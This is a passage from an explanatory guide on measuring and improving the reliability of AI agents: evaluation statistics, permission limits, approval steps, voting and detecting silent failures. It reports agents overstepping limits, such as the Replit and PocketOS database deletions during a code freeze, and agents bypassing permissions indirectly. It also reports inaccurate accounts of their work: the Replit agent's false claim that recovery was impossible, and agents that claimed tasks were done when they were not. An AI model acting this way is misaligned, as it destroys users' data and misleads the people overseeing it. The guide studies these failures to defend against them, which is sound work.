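Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. Suppose a team tests M tasks with N runs each. Let V be the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and W the average variance between runs of the same task, p(1 − p). The variance of the overall average is then

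(V + W / N) / M.

More runs per task shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both.

In a simulated example, an agent attempts each of 20 tasks 20 times and succeeds in 48% of the runs. Treating the 400 runs as 400 different tasks gives a standard error (the typical error of the average) of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure is 7.3 points, almost three times as large.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of runs, such as 100, among tasks. If the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, five runs on each of 20 tasks give a standard error of 7.6 points, while one run on each of 100 tasks gives 5.0. Increasing the first design to 100 runs per task would take 20 times as many runs and only reduce the error to 6.5 points.

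However, one run per task doesn't show which failures are systematic, so a team that also wants to know this has to repeat at least some tasks. If it cares only about a fixed set of tasks, such as five reports it produces every month, V no longer matters and repeated runs are enough.

These calculations assume that the runs of a task are independent and that the tasks are a random sample of the work the agent will do, but neither is guaranteed. If the team tests the old prompt on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, a fault at the model provider on Tuesday could affect every run of the new prompt. Alternating the two prompts reduces this risk. Getting a representative sample is harder. Ten snapshots from quiet weeks are weak evidence of how the agent will perform in the week before Christmas, and as Milletarì and Kundu note, more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

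### Measuring more than the success rate

Two agents can have the same success rate even if only one of them crashes when a tool times out or is most confident when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues derived four dimensions of reliability from how engineers judge it in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divided these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1. The table gives the main formulas.

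| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, actions and cost | For outcomes, (2p − 1)² for each task, averaged over tasks |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with rewording, tool faults and changed data formats | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
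| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does | 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations |

The overall score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The consistency score given earlier is one minus the ratio of the results' variance, p(1 − p), to its largest possible value, 0.25. This equals (2p − 1)², so the revenue agent scores 0.36 (1 − 0.16 / 0.25). An agent that always fails has no variance and scores 1, so consistency is meaningful only alongside the success rate.

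With few runs, the measure is also too high on average. An agent with a true success rate of 80% on a task will sometimes succeed in all five runs and score 1. Over many sets of five runs, its score averages 0.49, but the true value is 0.36.

The predictability formula is a form of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. Suppose the revenue agent is right in 80% of weeks. It scores 0.82 if its stated confidence is always 95%, and 0.84 if it is always 80%. In both cases, the finance manager can't use the confidence figure to decide which reports to check. If the agent's stated confidence is 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, it scores 0.98, and she can focus on the weeks with low confidence.

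### Small gains over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each model five times on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools may make consistent behavior easier than open-ended web research does.

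The dimensions improved at different rates. Newer models, especially Claude models, gave confidence ratings closer to their actual success rates, although agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Outcome consistency remained low. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs differ more. Another possible explanation is that the consistency formula gives a high score to a weak model that fails the same tasks every time.

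The study does not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, and some evidence suggests that consistency has since improved. In the business tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on far fewer tasks than GPT-5.4, though partly because there were more tasks that it failed on every attempt.

### Objections to measuring reliability separately

One objection to measuring reliability separately from capability is that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can report full confidence every time without being wrong.

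Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but point out that current agents are far from perfect, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two agents with the same accuracy below 100% can fail very differently, and a team can plan around failures only if they recur on the same tasks. The contrast between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 in the business tests supports this reply.

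The objection is stronger for a particular job than for agents in general. If a future model produced the weekly revenue report correctly in thousands of varied tests, the retailer would have little use for a separate consistency score.

Another objection is that reliability is not always desirable. Someone who uses an agent to brainstorm wants new ideas on each run, and an agent that varies its approach may find a way around an obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues reply that a team can change the weights or leave out a measure that conflicts with its goals. That is sensible, but different teams would then calculate the overall score differently, making it less useful for comparing agents and less informative than the separate measures.

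The researchers also acknowledge limits to their evidence. They used one harness for each benchmark, and another might give different results. The language model GPT-4o judged the safety violations and could have made mistakes. They ran the agents at temperature zero, which may make the agents look more consistent than they are at ordinary settings.

### Rewording the task

A rewording test takes little work to set up because the correct result stays the same, so the team can reuse its existing checks. For example, if the revenue agent's prompt changes from "Report last week's revenue" to "how much did we take last week?", the total should not change.

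Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. This may be because an airline agent has only a few valid ways to change a booking, while a web research agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a completely different search.

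In *ReliabilityBench*, agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% after heavier changes to it, which included irrelevant details and corrections partway through the request. The result is only a rough guide because the model is old and the 160 runs for each wording came from just 20 tasks.

A rewording test needs as many runs as any other comparison. To detect a fall in success rate from 80% to 70%, a team would need about 290 runs with each wording if it did not pair the results by task. Running each of five wordings three times would reveal only a severe problem.

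Changes in an agent's surroundings can matter as much as changes in wording. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* reports a test in which researchers changed the look of the computer screen without changing the task. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61% to 56%. GPT-5 also did slightly worse, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

### Breaking the tools on purpose

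In a fault-injection test, a program intercepts the agent's tool calls and makes some of them fail. Rabanser and colleagues gave each call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests. Most models kept nearly all of their accuracy.

This test was milder than it sounds because the program, as the researchers outline it, retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and the agent would see a fault in about 2% of its calls. The high scores show that agents cope with occasional errors, but not that they would cope with frequent failures at a database provider.

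Most of the injected faults also gave the agent a clear sign that something had gone wrong, since 90% were timeouts, server errors, refusals or lost connections. Another 5% were incomplete data, which is more dangerous for the revenue agent because a table missing Sunday's orders still produces a plausible total.

The retailer's team could test this by having the database return a table that is missing its last day, with no error message, and checking whether the report mentions the gap. It could run the same test with last week's data labeled with this week's date. *ReliabilityBench* includes both faults in its catalog, as partial responses and stale data. The agent may notice a fault in one run and miss it in the next, so the team should repeat each test many times too.

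## Limiting what a failed run can do

However many tests the retailer's team runs, the revenue agent will still get some weeks wrong. The harm from a failure depends on what the agent can do. If it can only read the sales database, a bad run usually means a wrong report, but if it can also change the database, a bad run could delete the orders. The team can limit the harm by restricting the agent's access and setting some of its steps in advance. Running the agent several times can also help, but only against some kinds of failure.

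### How companies limit their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), is the fullest account of current practice. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents. Of the 306 survey responses, 86 described agents in production or in a pilot, and the main results cover only those. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

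Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent takes at most about ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Of 31 respondents, 74% relied on people to evaluate the agent's outputs and 52% used an LLM judge, often alongside people. Teams in 16 of the 20 interviews used a fixed workflow, in which developers set the sequence of tasks beforehand. For example, one insurance approval agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but cannot skip any. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes cannot reach live systems.

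Of the interviewed teams, six gave their agents read-only access, three used sandboxes, one built a restricted interface to its production tools, and one limited the agent to the permissions of the person using it. Pan and colleagues think these limits are why agents reach production even though practitioners rank reliability as their biggest problem.

The percentages are rough. With 31 answers, a share of 74% has a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 86%. That interval assumes a random sample, but the researchers recruited largely through their own networks and events, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Research prototypes took more steps than deployed agents, but this doesn't show that step limits made the deployed agents succeed. The findings also reflect the models in use in 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3.

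Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by customers' agents. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls and could not detect safeguards outside the text it was given. The sample counts tool calls rather than agents, so agents that make many calls carry more weight.

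Some agents now work for much longer without a person. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Progress towards full autonomy looked slower in IT operations. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) audited 28 published records of language models in that field. Only 13 described operational systems, and none showed an agent with broad control over both diagnosing and fixing problems.

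### The Replit deletion: an instruction is not a limit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

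According to SaaStr, Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked after its queries returned nothing. That is weak evidence of the cause, since the agent had just been wrong about the recovery.

The conditions that made the deletion possible are clearer. Replit used the same database for testing and for live data, and the agent had permission to delete it. The platform had no way to enforce a freeze, so the freeze existed only as text in the model's input. Such text makes a forbidden action less likely but can't rule it out, because the model still generates each action by sampling. If an agent obeys a rule 99.9% of the time, it has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 1,000 opportunities. With an enforced limit, the database checks the agent's permissions and rejects a forbidden command whatever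 the model has written.

Replit has since added such a limit. According to Replit's *Production databases*, each published app now has separate development and live databases, and the agent cannot modify the live one but reads its data through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the live database take effect only when the user approves them, and Replit flags those that could remove data. A renamed column can still lose its contents if the user does not confirm that it is a rename.

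A newer model did not prevent a similar loss at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command to its cloud provider, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours. Backups protect against an agent only if the agent cannot reach them, and Jarmak, discussing a report of a nine-second deletion at the same provider, traces the loss to credentials that gave access to both the database and the backups.

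### What each limit contains

No single limit covers every failure. The table shows how the retailer could apply the main ones to the revenue agent.

| Limit | Example | Failure it contains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | The agent always compares its total with the accounts before sending the report | It skips the check | The check passes a wrong total |
| Ordinary code for loops and branches | A program requests each day's sales in turn | The agent leaves out a day or counts it twice | One day's total is wrong |
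| Read-only access | The agent can query tables but not change them | It deletes or overwrites orders | It reports a wrong figure or reveals customer data |
| Sandbox | The agent tests its repair on a copy of the pipeline | A faulty repair corrupts live data | The repair works only on the copy |
| Restricted interface | The agent can call "reload one day's orders" but cannot write its own commands | It issues an unexpected command | It reloads the wrong day |
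| Least privilege | The agent can edit one pipeline file for one hour | A mistake spreads to other systems | It damages that file |
| Reversible action | The system saves a snapshot before each repair | A bad repair causes permanent loss | People act on wrong data before anyone notices |
| Approval | An analyst must accept a repair before it goes live | The agent makes an irreversible change nobody wanted | The analyst misses the error |

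Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task requires, and only for as long as needed. Jarmak recommends making read-only access the default and granting each write permission for one named action on one target, with an expiry time. An agent that diagnoses a failed software release could read the logs and settings freely. If it proposed restoring the previous version, a person could authorize that one change.

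Read access should be set separately from write access, because an agent that can read too little also makes mistakes. Jarmak cites a company that reported its internal agents reasoned from incomplete information when their permissions were narrow, and that small mistakes had large consequences when permissions were broad. To write its report, the revenue agent may need to read the refunds table, the pipeline's logs and the accounts, but it doesn't need to change any of them. It should not see customers' names and addresses, because anything it reads could end up in its output.

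An agent can also bypass its permissions indirectly. For example, one that cannot delete a backup may be able to retrieve an administrator's password or call another service that can delete it. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the user, but told Pan and colleagues that the agent could still get around the restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

The team should therefore test what each of the agent's accounts can do. A forbidden write should fail under the ordinary account. Under the temporary account, the approved action should succeed and related destructive actions should still fail. Jarmak advises repeating these tests whenever a role or tool changes.

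These tests are necessary even when the agent completes its tasks. Jarmak reports results from AgentS4D, a benchmark of 328 workplace tasks with planted risks, tested on 20 combinations of harness and model. In 66% of the 6,560 runs, the agent completed the task but also triggered a predefined sign of unsafe behavior. Because the researchers planted the risks, we shouldn't expect the same rate in ordinary work, but the result shows that a success score can hide unsafe actions.

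Practitioners' stated preferences match most of these limits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how 107 software practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 98% were more willing to grant a request if access was read-only, and 82% were more willing if the environment was isolated. However, 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a machine. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete an entire C drive while working in a confined environment. This interviewee relies on backups and version control to undo mistakes.

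### Keeping loops and branches in ordinary code

In many agents, the model decides which step comes next and when the work is finished. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that an ordinary program should make these decisions whenever the structure of the task is known. Suppose an agent has to summarize eight web pages. If the model controls the loop, it may fetch the first page twice, miss the fifth or stop early. A three-line program can avoid these errors by going through all eight pages and calling the model once for each summary, though the summaries may still be wrong.

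In *DMAIC-Bench*, agents sometimes went on to an analysis that the result of a statistical check had ruled out. An agent cannot do this if a program, rather than the agent, reads the recorded result and chooses the next step.

A workflow can also make a separate checking step mandatory. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), one agent proposes equations for how a material responds to force, and a second tests them with fixed numerical tools. Without the second agent, about one in ten of Claude Opus 4.7's proposals broke physical laws. The workflow therefore always runs the check instead of letting the first agent decide whether to run it.

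For a less predictable task, such as searching a codebase for security problems, the program can set a maximum number of steps and stopping conditions, while the model chooses each step. Qi and colleagues accept that research or brainstorming without known stages may work better if the model controls the process.

Qi and colleagues tested their system on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer screen. It completed 86.8% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a limit of 15 steps. The same model had scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. The two harnesses differ in more than what controls the loop, so the gain may have several causes. Qi and colleagues also argue that errors must compound over a long run, which is too pessimistic when an agent notices and repairs its mistakes. The argument for a simple loop doesn't depend on this claim, because code guarantees the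 order of the steps with almost no overhead.

### Approval before an irreversible action

For actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, an approval step can pause the run until someone accepts the action. This is most useful when the request specifies the exact action and its effect. A reviewer can check a request like "Refund $86 on order 4417 to the original card" but not one like "Allow the agent to continue?"

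Approval becomes less useful when agents request it often. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, and suspects that many do so by reflex. Jarmak therefore recommends asking for approval of meaningful decisions rather than every low-level command. For example, an analyst could approve a whole pipeline repair but decide separately whether to allow deletion.

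The alternative is an automatic permission checker, which Anthropic made the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. A classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Inside Anthropic, the checker stopped an agent that had failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website.

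In one test, the checker blocked 89% of dangerous commands. Willison thinks it is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that the other 11% would have run. After Anthropic improved the checker with help from the safety company Apollo Research, it missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks designed to defeat it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

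*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) points out that a checker also has to work out what the user has authorized. An analyst who asks the agent to "clean up the old sales tables" may or may not have authorized deletion, and the checker can misread her request just as the agent can. A checker is therefore safer on top of enforced permissions than in place of them. Current products do not always make this easy. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

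### Retrying without repeating the action

The simplest remedy for an intermittent failure is to try again. If the revenue agent's query times out because the database is busy, a second attempt a minute later will probably work, and reading the same data twice does no harm.

Retrying an action is risky because the first attempt may have succeeded. Suppose a customer service agent issues an $86 refund, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error and issues the refund again, so the customer receives $172.

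The remedy is to make the action idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Before the first attempt, the harness gives the refund a unique identifier and saves the full request. If it has to retry, it sends the saved request with the same identifier. The payment service matches the identifier to the earlier request and returns that result instead of paying again. The harness should not have the model regenerate the request, because the new version might have a different identifier or amount.

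If the payment service does not support identifiers, the harness can look up the customer's refunds before it tries again. If that is inconclusive, Jarmak recommends recording the outcome as unknown and resolving it separately. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat unfinished work as done. In a case Jarmak describes, an agent resumed an earlier attempt, found a nearly complete task list and declared the job done, although neither attempt had changed anything.

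Reliable records of progress can greatly reduce failures in conventional software. Netflix reported that temporary faults caused about 4% of its cloud deployments to fail, even though its software already retried. The rate fell to 0.0001% after Netflix moved the work to a system that records each step and resumes after a fault. Jarmak notes that Netflix measured this itself and changed several things at once. Such a system also cannot correct a model's bad decision, so if a model decides to issue a wrong refund, the system will carry it out.

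### Repeating the work and checking the result

When the agent proposes a repair, the team can run it up to three times and keep the first result that passes a check. If each run has an independent 80% chance of success, at least one of three runs succeeds 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³). In the flight delay study, choosing the best of three programs also raised the typical score.

The check has to be good, however. Suppose it accepts every correct repair but also half of the wrong ones. Each attempt then has an 80% chance of producing a correct repair that passes, a 10% chance of a wrong one that passes, and a 10% chance of being rejected. With three attempts, the team ends up with a correct repair 88.8% of the time:

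0.8 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1²) = 0.888.

Unlimited attempts would raise this only to 88.9%, because the team stops as soon as a wrong repair passes the check. Near that limit, improving the check helps more than adding runs.

### Majority vote

The weekly report has no such check, so the team could instead run the agent three times and use the figure that at least two runs agree on. If each run is correct 80% of the time and the runs fail independently, all three are correct with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so a majority vote gives the correct figure 89.6% of the time.

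*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which voting among samples from one model raised accuracy on grade-school math problems by 17.9 percentage points. It adds that the gain shrinks as the model's single-run accuracy improves and disappears when errors are fully correlated.

Correlation between failures matters a lot for an agent that does the same job every week. All four agents below are correct in 80% of runs overall, but their failures are spread differently across weeks. The table assumes that all wrong runs in the same week give the same wrong figure.

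| Pattern of failures | One run | Vote of three | Vote of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of success every week | 80% | 89.6% | almost 100% |
| Always wrong in 10% of weeks, 88.9% chance of success in the others | 80% | 86.9% | 90% |
| Always wrong in 20% of weeks, always right in the others | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% chance of success in 25% of weeks, always right in the others | 80% | 77.6% | 75% |

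In the last row, voting makes the agent worse. In the difficult weeks, most runs give the wrong answer and outvote the occasional correct one. This could happen if the database contained a misleading column that most runs chose.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a general version of the problem for yes-or-no questions. In its model, each voter's answer depends partly on luck that all voters share and partly on luck of its own. If a single voter is correct with probability α and ρ is the shared part of the variance, the error rate with unlimited voters is

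Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are 80% accurate and share half of the variance, the error rate never falls below about 12%.

Using different models does not necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%. The vote may have scored lower partly because it counted weak models as much as strong ones.

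Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of dissimilar models with other groups of similar capability. The dissimilar groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the rate was 9.0 per 100 questions instead of 9.9. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100, on a very hard test where the dissimilar groups also left more questions without a majority answer.

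Knowing that the runs disagree can be more useful to the retailer than the winning figure. If the runs fail independently 20% of the time, the team could accept a report only when all three totals match. A wrong report would then pass in at most 0.8% of weeks, but someone would have to investigate almost half of all weeks (48% if every wrong run gives the same figure). The team would still accept any error that all three runs share. Whatever rule the team uses, it should compare the runs before the agent acts, because otherwise all three runs could issue the same refund.

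### What the limits cost

A fixed workflow can handle only the cases its developers anticipated. If the retailer opens a second online shop with its own database, an agent restricted to the old tables will leave out those sales. Each approval also takes someone's time, and an agent can sit idle overnight waiting for one.

Some evidence suggests that teams restrict agents more than they need to. Anthropic reports that among its internal users, Claude Code's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Business users who adopted its automatic checker also produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Both results come from the company that sells the product, and neither isolates the effect of looser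 limits. Engineers may have become better at using the agent, and those who adopted the checker may already have been more productive.

Coding agents have more freedom than the fixed workflows in Pan and colleagues' interviews. In another analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Because the agent makes most of the decisions about how to carry out the work, enforced permissions matter more.

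A stronger model may need fewer limits, depending on what each limit is for. A fixed sequence or a cap on steps often compensates for poor planning, so it may become unnecessary with a new model. A team can relax it when tests show that the model plans well. A ban on deleting backups protects against a loss that would be unacceptable even if very rare. If an agent deletes one by mistake in one run out of 100,000 and runs 500 times a day, the team can expect this to happen about every 200 days. The revenue agent never needs to delete a backup, so the ban does not interfere with its work.

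Between these cases, Jarmak suggests extending an agent's authority one type of action at a time. The retailer might first require approval for every pipeline repair. If the agent's proposals to reload a missing day of orders are correct in many supervised cases, the team could let it make that repair without approval, with a snapshot taken first. Success with reloads would not justify letting it change the structure of a table.

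## Noticing failures once the agent is in use

Once the revenue agent is allowed to reload a missing day of orders without approval, nobody checks each repair before it takes effect, so the retailer has to catch bad repairs afterwards. Ordinary monitoring software reacts to crashes, timeouts and error codes, so it misses silent failures. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalog of faults in the systems that serve language models, points out that these failures return the code "200 OK", pass every standard health check and seldom appear in bug reports or incident reviews. A team that judges its agent by recorded incidents will therefore overestimate how reliable it is.

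### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

The most detailed record of such failures is Wu's *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026). Wu runs a personal assistant on a single Mac. The assistant chats over WhatsApp and Discord, maintains a collection of notes and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as an evening digest. It had 4,286 automated tests and a daily audit with 827 further checks.

Over eight weeks in the spring of 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the assistant failed while all its automated indicators stayed green. Wu traced each one to its cause and sorted them into five classes:

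| What went wrong | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaves differently from the development one | 1 | A text tool crashed on certain characters and stopped the monitoring script for seven days |
| The code rests on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran in a fallback mode for five days |
| A program drops an error or its cause | 5 | An alert showed only a generic error code because three programs in a row had discarded the real reason, an exhausted quota |
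| The system turns an error into believable content | 4 | The assistant reported an industry crisis that did not exist |
| Someone omits a step, or a diagnostic tool fails unnoticed | 8 | Nobody added a finished job to the schedule, so it never ran |

The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest case, macOS was blocking the scheduled backups from an external disk. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned nothing, and the records listed this as a normal result. Faults inside a single program were usually noticed quickly, while those in the connections between programs, where no test ran, lasted longest.

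In about 70% of cases, a person discovered the failure by reading the assistant's output. For instance, a digest looked shallow, or the previous day's analysis had not arrived. Automated tests caught almost none of the failures, partly because Wu selected only silent failures, which exclude faults that a test catches in time. Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, with no coding allowed.

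### How an error message became an industry report

One of the assistant's nightly jobs has a language model look for themes across about 290 notes. The model first extracts signals from groups of notes and then combines the signals into a report.

One night, a malformed character in text from the web interrupted the program while it was writing a request to the model. The server received only part of the request and replied with "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". A logging function printed this error to the channel the script used for results, so the script saved the error messages as if they were signals from the notes.

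In the second stage, the model had to find a common theme in this material. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the assistant sent it out as a routine digest. No check flagged it. The most important fix changed a few characters so that diagnostic messages went to the separate error channel.

Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". A language model that receives an error message instead of data can turn it into fluent text that gives the reader no reason for doubt, whereas an ordinary program will often crash or print something obviously wrong.

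### What the checks could prevent

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the daily audit, as it stood before each one, could have caught it. The audit could have caught none of them, although it would have given a partial warning of two. Twelve incidents involved something that no check had ever covered. Wu also found that the checks added after each incident would at least partly prevent a repeat of the same kind of failure in 13 cases (87%).

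Wu concludes that checks prevent old failures from recurring but do not predict new ones. The 0% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the sample would have excluded any incident the audit caught in time. The 87% is the operator's own judgment of checks the operator helped write.

The study is also limited to one system, whose operator is the paper's author. Claude helped to build the assistant and to write the incident reports and the paper. No independent reviewer classified the incidents. The sample includes only failures that someone eventually found, so those that went unnoticed longest may be missing. Wu also suggests that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. At a company whose agent serves a thousand customers a day, no one person could read enough of the output to notice as much.

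### Automating the reader

In a follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), Wu tried to automate part of this reading. The program applies five fixed rules to the assistant's output, such as a search for error codes in text meant for the user. When a rule finds a match, an LLM judge examines the text and must support any problem it reports with an exact quotation. If the quotation does not appear in the text, the program discards the reported problem.

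The rules caught all six known examples of fabricated content and raised no false alarm on four good outputs. They missed all four examples of new kinds of fabrication, including an invented conference acceptance. Wu also reviewed 24 incidents and found that 16 left no trace in anything the assistant sent to its user. A job that never runs, for example, produces no text to check.

The program then ran for 12 days with its alarms on and raised none. Wu had committed in advance not to present a quiet period as a success, because it could mean either that nothing had gone wrong or that the program had missed a failure. It also raised no alarms over another 56 days of recorded runs. During that time, Wu noticed that a nightly report had invented a label for the credibility of a source. None of the five rules covered this, so Wu added a sixth the same day.

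### What each method can catch

The retailer can choose among several methods of detection, and each has its own blind spot.

| Method | Example of what it catches | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on the output | A report that covers only six days | A plausible total that ignores refunds |
| Comparison with source records | A total that does not match the orders and refunds tables | Orders that never reached those tables |
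| LLM judge | An agent that never opened the refunds table | A wrong figure with a convincing explanation |
| Disagreement between runs | A refund rule that the agent forgets in one run out of five | A refund rule that it forgets every time |
| Monitor during the run | An agent that keeps repeating a failed query | A run that looks normal but adds up the wrong column |
| Person reading the report | A strange result that no rule covers | An error in a report that nobody has time to read |

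### Rules and source records

A fixed rule takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and can be very accurate if the task has a known structure. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested two such rules on agents that had to gather figures with tools and state a total. One recalculated the total from the tool results the agent had received, and the other checked that the agent had made every required tool call.

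Dubey wrote the rules after looking at failed runs, then tested them unchanged on 120 new runs. Together, the rules caught 93% of the failures and flagged none of the 64 correct runs. The true rate of false alarms could still be almost 5%, by the rule of thumb that puts the upper limit at 3/n when none occur in n runs.

Checking a total against the tool results doesn't catch errors in the results themselves. If the pipeline loses Sunday's orders, the revenue agent can add up the remaining orders correctly and pass the check. To catch the error, the retailer would need an independent record, such as the payments that reached its bank. The checks described earlier for silent errors in data agents had a similar gap, because they caught faulty joins but rarely a wrong choice of data.

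Source records are also the obvious place to check what an agent claims to have done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer service conversations, of which 1,730 had failed. In 45% of the airline failures and 48% of the retail ones, the agent ended by saying it had completed the customer's request, although the database was not in the correct final state. The share was only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, though telecom differed in other ways too.

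A benchmark specifies the correct final state of the database, but a company usually doesn't know what that state should be. The company can still have a program look up each refund the agent says it has issued. This check catches refunds that were never issued, but not refunds that went to the wrong customer.

### LLM judges

Where no fixed rule applies, many teams use an LLM judge to decide whether a run succeeded. Advani tested five judge models with several prompts and measured how well they separated false claims of success from real ones, using AUROC (the same measure as AUC in the flight delay study). No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, while guessing scores 0.5. The judges tended to count confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had done the work.

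A simple statistical classifier, trained on the wording of labeled conversations, reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false claims, and half of its flags were correct. However, it needs training examples from the same kind of work. Its AUROC fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

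Advani also reports that the best judge caught only 13% of false claims when it flagged 10% of conversations. That figure exaggerates the classifier's lead, because the published figures imply that false claims made up about 7% of the classifier's test set but about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of conversations in the judge's set could have caught only 22% of the false claims. The AUROC figures are a fairer comparison because they do not depend on how common failures are.

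A judge's accuracy also depends on what it is given to read. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that received only the request and the reply had the same input as for the correct runs. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, and flagged the correct runs just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

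Step-by-step instructions did not help the judges in Advani's tests. The faults in Mohammadi's study were single changes to scripted runs, which are probably easier to spot than the mistakes real agents make. Advani's judges are older models, and today's best may do better.

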